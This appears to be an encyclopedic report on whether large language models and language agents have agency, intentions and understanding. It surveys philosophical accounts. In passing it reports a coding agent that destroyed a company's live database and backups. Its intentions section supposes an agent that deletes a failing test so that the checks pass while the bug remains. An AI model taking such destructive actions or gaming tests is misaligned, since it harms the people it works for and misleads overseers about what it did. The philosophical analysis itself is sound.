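# Whether large language models have agency, and how agency relates to knowledge and understanding

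## What do "agency", "knowledge" and "understanding" mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting how a given text will continue. Companies now connect these models to other software, so that their output can be used to send an email, edit a file or run a command on a server. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this is action, and whether the model knows or understands anything in the process.

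A coding agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. When the founder asked why, the agent's reply included "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*.

The agent may have deleted the database as a careless employee might, or the deletion may have just happened, as when a disk fails. If it was an act, it may have been the act of destroying a company's data or only the act of running a command. At face value, the apology implies that the agent could have understood but on this occasion did not. But the same network generated both the command and the apology, and the apology may be only a plausible guess about what went wrong. Such a statement is a *self-report*, meaning a model's output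 about its own states, reasons or behaviour.

### From predicting text to running commands

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. During training, the network processes a huge body of writing, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a *base model*, a network trained only to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions.

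Companies then train the base model further on example questions with good answers. Human raters also rank alternative answers, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, adjusts the weights to favor the sort of answer that raters prefer. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The result is a *chat assistant* such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers users in a fairly steady role. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that this extra training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it affects more than the model's manners.

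A *language agent* adds a loop to the language model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where the harness is ordinary computer code around the model. The harness puts the task and any stored notes into a prompt, and the model generates text. If the text has the form of a command, the harness runs the command, pastes the result into the next prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or something fails. The weights usually stay fixed throughout, but the model's outputs now alter something outside the conversation.

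### Base model, chat assistant or language agent?

An answer that is true of one of these can be false of another, but much of the literature just says "LLMs" without specifying which it means. A base model continues a ransom note as readily as a recipe. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey, reports a proposal that a model predicting text can sometimes form a partial picture of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote it. That would make it a model *of* agents, but something can model an agent without being one, as a novelist's notes on a character do.

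The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Lin uses as a case study, shows why the choice matters. In the company's own app, it refuses to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or gives the official line. Part of this behaviour comes from the model's weights and part from filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite its answers. Outside groups have retrained the published weights so that the model answers questions on these subjects without losing its reasoning ability. Whether DeepSeek-R1 "wants" to avoid these subjects cannot be answered until it is clear whether the name means the original weights, the app with its filters, or a retrained version.

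The same problem arises for knowledge. A deployed system can hold information in its weights, in the text the model is currently processing, or in outside stores such as documents and user profiles. Lin cites a result on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, in which giving GPT-4 retrieved material raised its accuracy by 32.6–49.0% relative to the same model without it. The weights held no more information than before, so if anything knew the additional answers, it was the larger system.

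Some authors therefore look for agency in the larger system from the outset. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) suggests that an architecture containing a model could be an agent if its accessible history, repertoire and environment always influence its actions and goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on deceptive AI, points out that users can prompt the same model into any number of roles, so it has no single identity to hold the beliefs and goals that researchers ascribe to it. The role of a chat assistant partly answers this objection, but only to the extent that the model keeps to that role.

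### Behaviour and action

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise my arm. Most philosophers' answers involve intention. Driving a car is an action but sneezing is not, even though sneezing also involves complicated movements and helps clear the nose.

This report distinguishes two senses of agency. *Minimal agency* is selecting behaviour because of its expected contribution to a goal, with no claim about beliefs or awareness. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, plausibly has it, since it picks moves by their estimated effect on its chance of winning. *Intentional agency* is acting for reasons, based on beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will turn it on. Donald Davidson's account of action made this pattern standard.

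Both definitions depend on the word "because", so output that only happens to serve a goal does not meet either of them. A horoscope can contain good career advice, for example, but nobody chose its words for their effect on the reader's career. One way to test for the "because" is to change the circumstances, such as by blocking one route to the goal, and see whether the system adapts by finding another. An *action disposition* is a stable tendency to act in ways that promote a goal across varied circumstances. It is evidence of minimal agency, but it does not distinguish a chess program from a chess player, since both can have one.

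### Knowing that, knowing how, understanding why

A carpenter knows *that* oak is harder than pine. She knows *how* to saw a straight line, a skill she may be unable to put into words. She understands *why* a plank splits along the grain, so she can say what would happen if she cut it the other way. Suppose the plank she is sawing belongs to Smith, but she doesn't know that. She is intentionally sawing a plank, and she knows she is without having to watch her hands. She is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, and doesn't know she is doing so, although there is only one act of sawing. Philosophers say that people intend and know their acts *under a description*. *Practical knowledge* is Elizabeth Anscombe's term for the knowledge an agent has, without observing herself, of what she is intentionally doing.

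The same gap can occur in a coding agent. A model may generate a correct statement that a deletion is permanent, a correct command to perform it, and a correct explanation of why the backups would be lost too. It may still have no internal state, when it issues the command, that marks this database as the live one. The result would be *context-blind behaviour*, which is output that suits the wording or the immediate task but not the situation, a mismatch that an ordinary informed person would notice.

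Here a *representation* means an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses, and that can be wrong. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet ___", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Researchers have found activity inside language models that shows whether the subject is singular or plural. This finding alone shows only that the information is present. When they erased the information, the models got worse at agreement, which is good evidence that the models had been using it. Millière and Buckner add that neither test establishes that the state can be wrong. To say that a state is wrong, one needs an account of what it is supposed to be about, and the usual accounts are based on the history that shaped it.

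Behaviour is harder to interpret without examining the model's internal workings. *Competence* is an underlying ability, *performance* is what a model does on a given occasion, and either can be a poor guide to the other. A model can pass a test because the questions were in its training data, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. One deleted database is therefore weaker evidence of what the agent understood than the founder might reasonably feel it is.

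"Understanding" can also mean, more broadly, grasping a language or a subject. Lin distinguishes *functional understanding*, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Whether a system that acts or understands also has conscious experience is a separate question.

### Four combinations

Agency and understanding can come apart, at least on paper, which leaves four positions to take on language models. All four have defenders.

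A driver who steers toward home and understands the road signs has both agency and understanding. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that language models have both too. Their argument, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, starts from the observation that people ask models questions and the models answer. It holds that answering is an act that requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to reply, so anyone who grants that models answer must grant that they have beliefs and intentions. The first step is the most open to challenge, because people also say that a calculator "gives the answer" without meaning that it has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a narrower claim, about language agents. On one well-known view, to have a belief is to have an internal item with the right content and the right causal powers. Language agents have sentences that play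 this role, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that they have a language of thought, namely English. It concedes that a philosopher who defines belief by how human cognition works may not agree.

*Is the Pope Catholic?* (2023) retells a famous thought experiment that illustrates agency without understanding. A person alone in a room deliberately follows a book of instructions for manipulating the symbols of a language she does not know, and most people conclude that she understands none of what the symbols mean. Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, thinks language models likewise handle text with extraordinary success but without any understanding. The philosopher Maud van Lier, who disagrees with him, quotes his description of an ability to act that no longer depends on any need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". The announcement for his lecture, Moritz College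 of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, adds that AI systems also act without intention, so he cannot mean intentional agency. His earlier work with Sanders required only interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity for agency, and *From AI to Octopi and Back* objects that an octopus's tentacles meet all three criteria without being agents.

Humans offer few clear cases of understanding without agency. A completely paralysed patient who follows the conversation at her bedside comes close, though she may still be choosing what to attend to. Sahlgren and Carlsson, in *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), hold that a language model has no will or intent of its own, because it produces output only when prompted and the human operator supplies the purpose. It therefore lacks *communicative intent*, which is what a speaker is trying to bring about in a hearer by saying something. They deny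 that this settles whether it understands. If intent were the test, a simple scripted chatbot with a built-in goal would understand language more fully than a model with near-human reading comprehension, which seems backwards. Their point about prompting is weaker now that a language agent may take many steps after a single instruction, but their point about who supplies the purpose holds up better. Lin (2026) reaches nearly the same conclusion, that models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but no unified beliefs or intentions.

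*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) calls ChatGPT a "library-that-talks", able to take part in tasks that have a purpose but without autonomous agency. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) draws on biology to deny that artificial "agents" are proper agents. *AI and World Models* (2026) goes further than these claims about agency, holding that a language model does not feel, believe, understand or prefer. It attributes the impression that a model does these things to what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the habit of treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and warns that human judgement about other minds is highly unreliable. That is a good reason to distrust the impression, but it is not evidence that the impression is false, because unreliable judges can miss a mind that exists as well as see one that doesn't.

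Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. Floridi can be right that ChatGPT has a thin sort of agency while Barandiaran and Almendros are right that it has no autonomous agency. A base model could lack beliefs even if *AI Wellbeing* is correct about language agents.

### "It only predicts tokens"

One argument for the full denial, which skips all these distinctions, commits what Millière and Buckner call the *redescription fallacy*. The argument is that because the model learned by predicting the next token, it only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or understand. This leaves out the later training, which optimises the network for other things, such as answers that people judge helpful. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it also produced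 eyes that can see.

Experiments support the second point. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find the value of a variable in small programs where one variable refers to another. For example, if a is 7, b is a, and c is b, then c is 7. Early in training the network relied on shallow tricks. Later it had a general procedure for following the chain, whatever the names and values, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on its internal states. Describing the output as a predicted token is accurate but leaves out this procedure. However, this network was built for the purpose, and the evidence from models that learned from ordinary text is more mixed. For example, they can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world overrides it when the valid conclusion is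 hard to believe.

The shortcut fails for another reason when applied to language agents. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a system that connects a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT selects its next database query by predicting the next token, so the two descriptions are compatible.

Exposing the fallacy does not show that any model understands anything, and facts about a model's design or training can still count against it. Mathematical results show that transformers cannot perform some computations unless engineers change the architecture or the way it runs. Patrick Butlin (2021) also makes a serious argument that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of training to give a network's internal states the function of representing the world rather than text. Mollo and Millière (2025)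 reply that later training on human preferences can give them this function, because it favours internal states that help produce factually accurate answers. The charge of fallacy does not bear on this dispute, which is about what a particular training history selects for.

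## Is a language model an agent?

Butlin doubts that next-token prediction can give a network representations of the world. But in *The Agency in Language Agents*, he argues that many systems built around language models are agents, although they probably lack desires. Barandiaran and Almendros examine much the same technology and deny that it has autonomous agency. Since both sides understand how the models work, their disagreement comes mostly from what they require of an agent.

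Two examples help to compare the requirements. In the first, someone asks a chat assistant for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". In the second, a developer gives a coding agent a program that fails one of its tests because it miscalculates delivery charges. The agent reads the error message, changes a line and runs the test again. It gets a different error, so it undoes the change and tries another, and repeats this until the test passes.

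### Learning what works

According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of Sorbonne teaching slides, Butlin counts something as an agent if and only if it can produce outputs "that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value". Instrumental value is value as a means to an end. Giving up a knight in chess has instrumental value if it leads to checkmate ten moves later. A system is sensitive to instrumental value if it modifies itself in response to information about its goals, so that its outputs become more likely to serve those goals over several steps.

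This is stricter than minimal agency, because the system has to learn. Butlin would exclude a chess program whose programmers wrote in every principle of good play, even if it picks moves for their expected contribution to winning, because it hasn't learned what works. An image classifier is also excluded, because it learns only to match pictures with labels, and its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. A lucky change that helps once does not count either.

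Butlin thinks some language models are agents, even though they choose words by sampling from a statistical model of human writing. He considers a chatbot with no further training a borderline case, which depends on whether *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same, is systematic enough. He counts a chat assistant such as ChatGPT as an agent because it has been trained on human ratings. Raters judge the whole answer, so this training favours early words partly for what they lead to later. His reservation is that the training deals with one reply at a time rather than with whole conversations, so the assistant has not practised asking a question now to improve a later reply.

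Butlin has fewer doubts about the characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A language model controls each of the 25 characters, using a text file of that character's memories. Before a character acts, software finds the memories relevant to its situation and adds them to the prompt. The model also periodically summarises what the character has been doing, and the summary goes into the file. The researchers told one character, Isabella Rodriguez, to organise a Valentine's Day party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and the characters who accepted changed their plans for the day. Butlin counts such characters as agents because memory and reflection allow them to learn systematically which outputs serve their goals. His clearest case is Reflexion, a type of language agent that evaluates its own attempts and uses each evaluation in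 the next attempt.

A sceptic can reply that all this is imitation. Training data contains countless records of programmers who met an error and tried one fix after another. A model could reproduce that pattern just because such records tend to continue that way, and its output would serve the goal only because the people it imitates were pursuing one. The slides treat this as an open empirical question. Researchers could give a coding agent a program that the usual fixes can't repair but a strange one can, and see whether it moves away from the usual ones. However, a good enough imitation of a resourceful programmer would also do that, and it would then be hard to say what the imitation lacks. Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further, because it rewards any output that passes the tests, including tricks that no programmer wrote down.

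The phrase "modifies itself" is a bigger problem for Butlin. A company's training algorithm modified the chat assistant, and the company switched that algorithm off before release, so the model that answers "Canberra" has fixed weights. When a dog learns to sit, the changes in its brain are the dog's own doing in a way that the assistant's training was not, even though the dog does not supervise them. The objection is much weaker for a coding agent that keeps notes on what has failed, because the notes and the loop that rewrites them are parts of the system.

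### Goals without desires

Butlin thinks that a system can have goals without desiring anything. He borrows an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn, whose Radioman is in a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios. Radioman sees no value in doing so, and the urge isn't connected to anything else he cares about. Most people would say that he has no reason to turn on a radio.

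Butlin therefore adds two conditions for having a desire. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, so that choosing an action that does not serve the goal counts as a mistake. It must also acquire and revise its goals through a process that tends to make them fit together, as when a person drops one ambition because it keeps frustrating another. Butlin leaves open whether language models have learned practical reasoning by learning to predict text. The Smallville characters fail the second condition, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters' reflections revise only their memories. Our coding agent probably fails it too, since its goal came from a developer's instruction a minute ago.

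The slides raise the question of whether these conditions are necessary for desire or only typical of human desire. A newborn wants milk before she has had any chance to reconcile that desire with other desires, which suggests that requiring a coherent history may be too strong. This objection affects Butlin's claims about desire, but not his verdict on agency.

### Agency by degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile of five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and the ability to act for reasons. A system can do well on one and badly on another. A chess program, for example, plans ahead well but affects nothing beyond the board.

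In Dung's view, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, language models have little autonomy, because they need prompts, and little direct effect, because they do not interact with the physical world. They do show goal-directedness, because they pursue objectives such as accurate text prediction or reward. On the whole, they are more like passive tools than actors that take the initiative.

The claim about accurate prediction comes close to the redescription fallacy, because a trained model doesn't necessarily pursue what its training optimised. If a chat assistant has a goal when it answers "Canberra", that goal is more plausibly to give a helpful answer than to predict accurately.

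Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also describe agency as a profile, and list seven capacities:

1. *Representation* of the surroundings, of the system's own state and of its possible behaviours.
2. *Goal-directedness*, which means having goals or values and using resources to achieve them.
3. *Expectation*, or assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. *Decision-making*, or selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
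5. *Planning and self-monitoring* over a sequence of actions.
6. *Learning* from differences between what the system expected and what happened.
7. *Autonomy*, or doing all of this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton set a low bar for some degree of agency. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room by wandering around and turns itself on when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a modest sort. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water as the larva, but the current would explain all of its movement.

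Early versions of ChatGPT score poorly on this list because they only react to prompts. An agent with tools does better. It might respond to a request for a cinema ticket by checking what is on, reading reviews, considering which films the user has liked before and buying the ticket, without anyone having specified these steps. The user still chose the goal, so the agent is free to choose only the subgoals and the plan. Chai and Railton do not think this limit disqualifies it from being an agent, though they point out that natural agents also form and change their ultimate goals.

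The list is so accommodating that it is unclear which missing capacities would rule a system out. A vacuum cleaner that starts whenever the dust passes a certain level counts as an agent, even though it need not assign expected values to anything and so seems to lack the third capacity. The list works better for comparing two systems than for deciding whether a single system is an agent.

### A history of one's own

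The philosophers John Symons and Syed AbuMusab recommend treating the agency of language models as a matter of degree. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil disagree. They think having some agent-like qualities differs in kind from being an agent, because people treat agents differently. For example, someone whose cat likes to push things off tables stops leaving mugs there. By contrast, people rely on machines without trusting them to understand why something is wrong.

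A cat is an agent, but it can't be relied on not to break a mug. How far to trust a coding agent likewise depends on how reliable it is and how well it takes account of consequences, and a system could do badly on both and still qualify as an agent.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil base their threshold for agency on the idea that some things are *up to* an agent. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the sofa, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does remarkable things by itself, but people decide whether it explores and how. What is up to an agent always depends on three factors: its *accessible history* (what that individual has learned and done), its *adaptive repertoire* (the expandable set of ways it can deal with its surroundings), and the *external environment*. These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which in turn change the factors.

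An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey wants food, learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open objects it has never seen another monkey attempt. None of this requires the agent to be alive or conscious.

By this standard, they argue, the Smallville characters can count as agents inside their simulated town, which is more than Park and colleagues claimed for them. Another system from that time, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to run chemistry experiments in a real laboratory. Given the name of a reaction, it searched the web, calculated quantities, read the instructions for a piece of equipment and ran the experiment. But it had four fixed modules and kept nothing from one experiment to the next, so it lacked the kind of history the Smallville characters had. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil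 concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents. They proposed combining the two designs and expected that someone soon would.

They also take hallucinations, the false or irrelevant answers that models sometimes give, as a sign that the models were not agents yet. This is a weak reason, because people with some memory disorders also make things up without knowing it and are still agents.

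### The bacterium

Barandiaran and Almendros set the most demanding conditions for agency. They work in the *embodied* and *enactive* tradition, which holds that a mind is something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, rather than information processing that could run on any hardware. They accept that it is difficult to deny that language models are agents on the information-processing view, but they object to that view. They argue that if every output of an information-processing system counted as an action, we would lose the distinction between reaching for a bicycle and being pushed toward it by the wind.

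They apply three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. *Individuality* means that the system produces or at least maintains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. *Normativity* means that the system's need to keep itself going determines what is good or bad for it. *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its interactions with its surroundings and adjusts them according to what is good or bad for it.

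A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane and chemical machinery that make it a distinct thing. Because that machinery can break down, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. The bacterium also causes its own changes of direction. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient benefits by her own standards too, but she has not acted, because the nurse caused the movement.

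The self-maintenance can also be non-chemical, because a person is also a network of habits that keep each other going. Her sense of herself as a philosopher, for example, gives her standards for a good day's work that have little to do with staying alive. A hunger striker is therefore not a counterexample. Although he is damaging his body, he acts as fully as anyone does because he is maintaining a different part of who he is.

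Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the condition of individuality, because people and machines keep it running and its own activity does not produce it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the network that transforms it and the hardware underneath. They say ChatGPT fails the condition of normativity too, because nothing is at stake for it and its training objective came from outside. They point out that a model can often identify an error in its answer when asked, but does not do so unprompted. They find that ChatGPT partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, but each word it generates becomes part of the input for the next, and memory and tools increase the share of the activity that comes from the system.

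They describe a language model as an *interlocutor automaton* rather than an agent. It is a machine that can hold up its side of a conversation and acts as an intermediary between its users and the human writing it learned from. An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but it does not set its own standards. They call its output *purpose-structured*, because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and *purpose-bounded*, because later training keeps the output within limits that make sense to people. A *task* is something that either a person or a machine can do. On this view, the task of repairing the delivery program is an action when a developer does it and an operation when a coding agent does.

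A language model can matter to agency even if it is not an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros coin the word *midtended* for cases in which a generative system takes part in forming a person's intention as well as carrying it out. A programmer who accepts a suggested line that she was about to write, or thinks she was, treats it as her own, although part of the process that led to it took place in the software.

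Barandiaran and Almendros explain well how a bacterium's standards come from maintaining itself, but this doesn't show that action always requires self-maintenance. People often adopt goals from parents and employers. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an agent can take on outside norms, provided it can also make its own. The dispute is therefore about whether a goal that comes entirely from outside can ever be enough for action. The example of the bacterium can't settle that, because a bacterium's standards come from within.

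### Do the verdicts of 2024 still hold?

The systems have changed a lot since these accounts appeared. Some coding agents run for hours on one instruction and keep notes between sessions. Developers train models with reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward depends on the result of many commands. Chai and Railton, who updated their paper in July 2026, write that most modern agents already have components for reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation.

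Butlin's reservation about chat assistants does not apply to this kind of training. If the reward comes when the delivery program works, training favours reading the error message first because of what that leads to many steps later. The case for calling these systems agents in his sense is now stronger than the one he made.

Dung's low ratings still suit an assistant that only answers questions, but they need revising for language agents. An agent that works for hours needs few prompts, and it affects the world directly without touching anything physical, as one did at PocketOS. Whether it acts *for reasons* is harder to determine, and running for longer does not settle the question.

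Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's verdict is now the most out of date, as they expected. Suppose the coding agent writes a small program to compare delivery charges, saves it, and finds and uses it again a week later on a different job. It then has a history that affects its work and a repertoire that it has enlarged itself, which they found missing in Coscientist. But many users run agents with no lasting memory, and one model may serve thousands of users with separate files of notes, so the history belongs to a particular installation and not to the model. It is also unclear whether such a system forms new goals in the way the monkey does. The comparison program was a new means to the developer's end. The agent would be closer to forming a new goal in their sense if it began to tidy up other people's charge tables because it had found that it could.

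Barandiaran and Almendros already discuss reasoning models and agents with tools and memory, and their main conclusion does not depend on how well the systems perform. They also warn that errors build up when nobody is watching. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and nothing repairs the failures, fifty steps all succeed only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). But a coding agent that reads its test results repairs some of its failures, so the calculation is too pessimistic for such agents. The same feedback weakens their remark that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it, because a failed test shows the agent that its first fix was wrong without a person telling it, although a person did write the test.

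Longer tasks do not help a model meet Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions of individuality and normativity, because ten hours of work do not make a system any more self-maintaining than ten seconds do. Cameras do not help either, because in their view images only add to the library unless the system actively explores surroundings that matter to it. *Test-time training*, which Chai and Railton mention, comes closer. It lets an agent go on adapting while it works, which bears on the complaint that a model's own activity leaves it unchanged. A hypothetical agent that had to pay for its computing time out of its earnings, and would stop if the money ran out, would also come closer, because bad work would threaten its existence. Barandiaran and Almendros could still object that engineers, not the agent, keep the servers working. But they leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital agency,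 and such a system would challenge their verdict in a way that a better score on a programming test would not.

### The two examples compared

The table applies each account to the question about Australia and to the delivery program. The assistant is assumed to have no memory of earlier conversations, and the coding agent is assumed to keep notes and to have had reinforcement training on long tasks. The authors do not discuss these exact cases, so the entries are derived from the conditions in their accounts.

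| Account | What it takes to be an agent | Assistant answers "Canberra" | Coding agent repairs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Sensitivity to instrumental value, gained by learning | Yes, with a reservation: its training covered single replies | Yes: it learns from each failed fix. Probably no desires |
| Dung | No single threshold; a profile on five dimensions | Low on autonomy and direct effects | Higher on autonomy, planning and direct effects; acting for reasons is uncertain |
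| Chai and Railton | Some of seven capacities, in varying degrees | Very little: it reacts to a prompt | A fairly high profile, with a goal that the developer chose |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | History, repertoire and environment shape its actions and goals, and it can form new goals | No: it has no history of its own to draw on | Close: it has a history and a growing repertoire, but perhaps no new goals |
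| Barandiaran and Almendros | A self-maintaining individual that is the source of its own norms and activity | No: an operation that a question sets off | No: more of the activity is its own, but the norms are not |

### Facts and words

Some of the disagreement in the table is about the meaning of "agent". In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium in Canada, Facal (2026) describes a tension between the computational and philosophical uses of the word. AI researchers often apply it without implying that a system has a point of view or bears moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean something richer.

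We can test how much of the disagreement depends on the word "agent" by describing the repair without it. Butlin, Barandiaran and Almendros could agree that the coding system uses the result of one fix to choose the next, that a developer supplied the goal, and that nothing bad happens to the system if it fails. They would then have little left to dispute about the repair. Barandiaran and Almendros come close to saying this when they write that language models with the right extensions may already deserve the name "autonomous agent", if it means an automatic system that handles a series of tasks efficiently.

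Changing the vocabulary would not settle another part of the dispute. Barandiaran and Almendros care about agency partly because they think that minds arose through the evolution of agents, and that calling a language model an agent implies that it is on the same path. Chai and Railton also connect agency with intelligence, but for a different reason. Acting produces feedback, and a system that compares the feedback with its expectations can learn things that nobody put into it. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, which became a champion by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. If they are right, flexible intelligence can develop from acting and learning without any self-maintenance. AlphaZero is good evidence for this within a board game, where the rules define success. Whether it also holds in open-ended surroundings is an empirical question,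 and the coding agents now in use are an early test.

Whether language agents only imitate goal pursuit is also a factual question, as is how much of what an agent does during a long run comes from the original prompt and how much from its own earlier work. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, the open factual question is whether a coding agent ever adopts a goal that nobody gave it.

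## Does a language model have goals and intentions of its own?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that miscalculates delivery charges, and the agent deletes the failing test. The remaining tests pass, but customers still pay the wrong charges. The agent may have been trying to correct the charges and misjudged how, or it may only have been trying to get rid of the error message. Either aim would be enough for minimal agency, as long as the agent chose the deletion because of what it would achieve. Intentional agency also requires the agent to act on beliefs and desires. Whether language models have only minimal agency therefore depends on whether they have goals and intentions in this fuller sense.

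"Of its own" can mean that a goal guides the system and is not just something an observer reads into its output. It can also mean that nobody else supplied the goal. An accountant who prepares a client's tax return got that goal from the client, but it still guides her work, and she clearly acts intentionally.

### Beliefs and desires come together

Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires both internal representations of the world and robust action dispositions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models have such representations, but they think it is an open question whether models have robust action dispositions.

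They consider two families of theories. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex and best explained by attributing them to it. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. A single act is never enough to identify either. A man carrying an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or he may be returning it to a friend. Only the rest of his behaviour shows which, so interpretationists require a system's behaviour to fit together across many occasions. According to *representationalism*, the view behind the argument in *AI Wellbeing*, a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role.

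Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A 2024 study by Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3 made higher offers if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it asked for less as responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can use game theory to deal with other agents. The evidence is modest, because a changed offer points to a goal only if the change serves that goal. The model might offer more to avoid rejection, or just because higher offers tend to follow a conversation about fairness.

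They find coding agents more striking. These agents often write out a plan, follow it and revise it when a step fails. It is easy to describe them as having beliefs about the code, wanting to meet the specification and intending to carry out the plan. But users set the goals, and sessions often start with no memory of earlier ones, though this is less true of agents that keep notes. The philosopher Raphaël Millière has also argued that training on human preferences produces only shallow tendencies that shift with the prompt. An agent's apparent goal may then be a mix of influences from its training, its standing instructions and the user's request.

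Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the case that language models have beliefs and desires. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its outputs as means to one end. They suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent is writing. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that explains its different outputs.

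Researchers can test the first reply by checking whether a model keeps to its goal within a session when circumstances change. Almost any polite answer fits the second reply, so it is too easy unless someone says in advance what a model that wanted to please would not do. Representationalists can also appeal to a network's internal states, which researchers can inspect far more completely than a brain's. But a state that doesn't guide behaviour reliably from one prompt to the next may not count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence does not settle the matter on either theory.

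### Would it still act if the outcome were coming anyway?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by a counterfactual. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent if it were certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows he will.

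In symbols, an agent that follows policy π intends the outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU, with Y held as under π in the circumstances W]

Here ΣU is the total value of the results to the agent, and E is its average under the agent's beliefs. The left side is the total value the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the total value it would expect from a different policy if Y were guaranteed in the circumstances W. In addition, no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances may satisfy the inequality, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

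For example, suppose the coding agent gains 10 points if the test passes and loses 2 points for the effort of repairing the program, and the repair is certain to work. Repairing gives 10 − 2 = 8 and doing nothing gives 0, so the agent makes the repair. If the test were going to pass anyway, doing nothing would give 10. Since 8 ≤ 10, the agent intends the test to pass. The repair also adds a line to a log file, which is worth nothing to the agent. If that line were going to appear anyway, doing nothing would still give 0, which is less than 8, so the log entry is a side effect.

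Suppose the repair also makes the code clearer, which is worth another 10 points, so repairing gives 18 in total. If only the pass or only the clearer code were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10, which is less than the 18 from repairing. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 20. The agent therefore intends the two outcomes together, which is why the definition applies to sets of outcomes.

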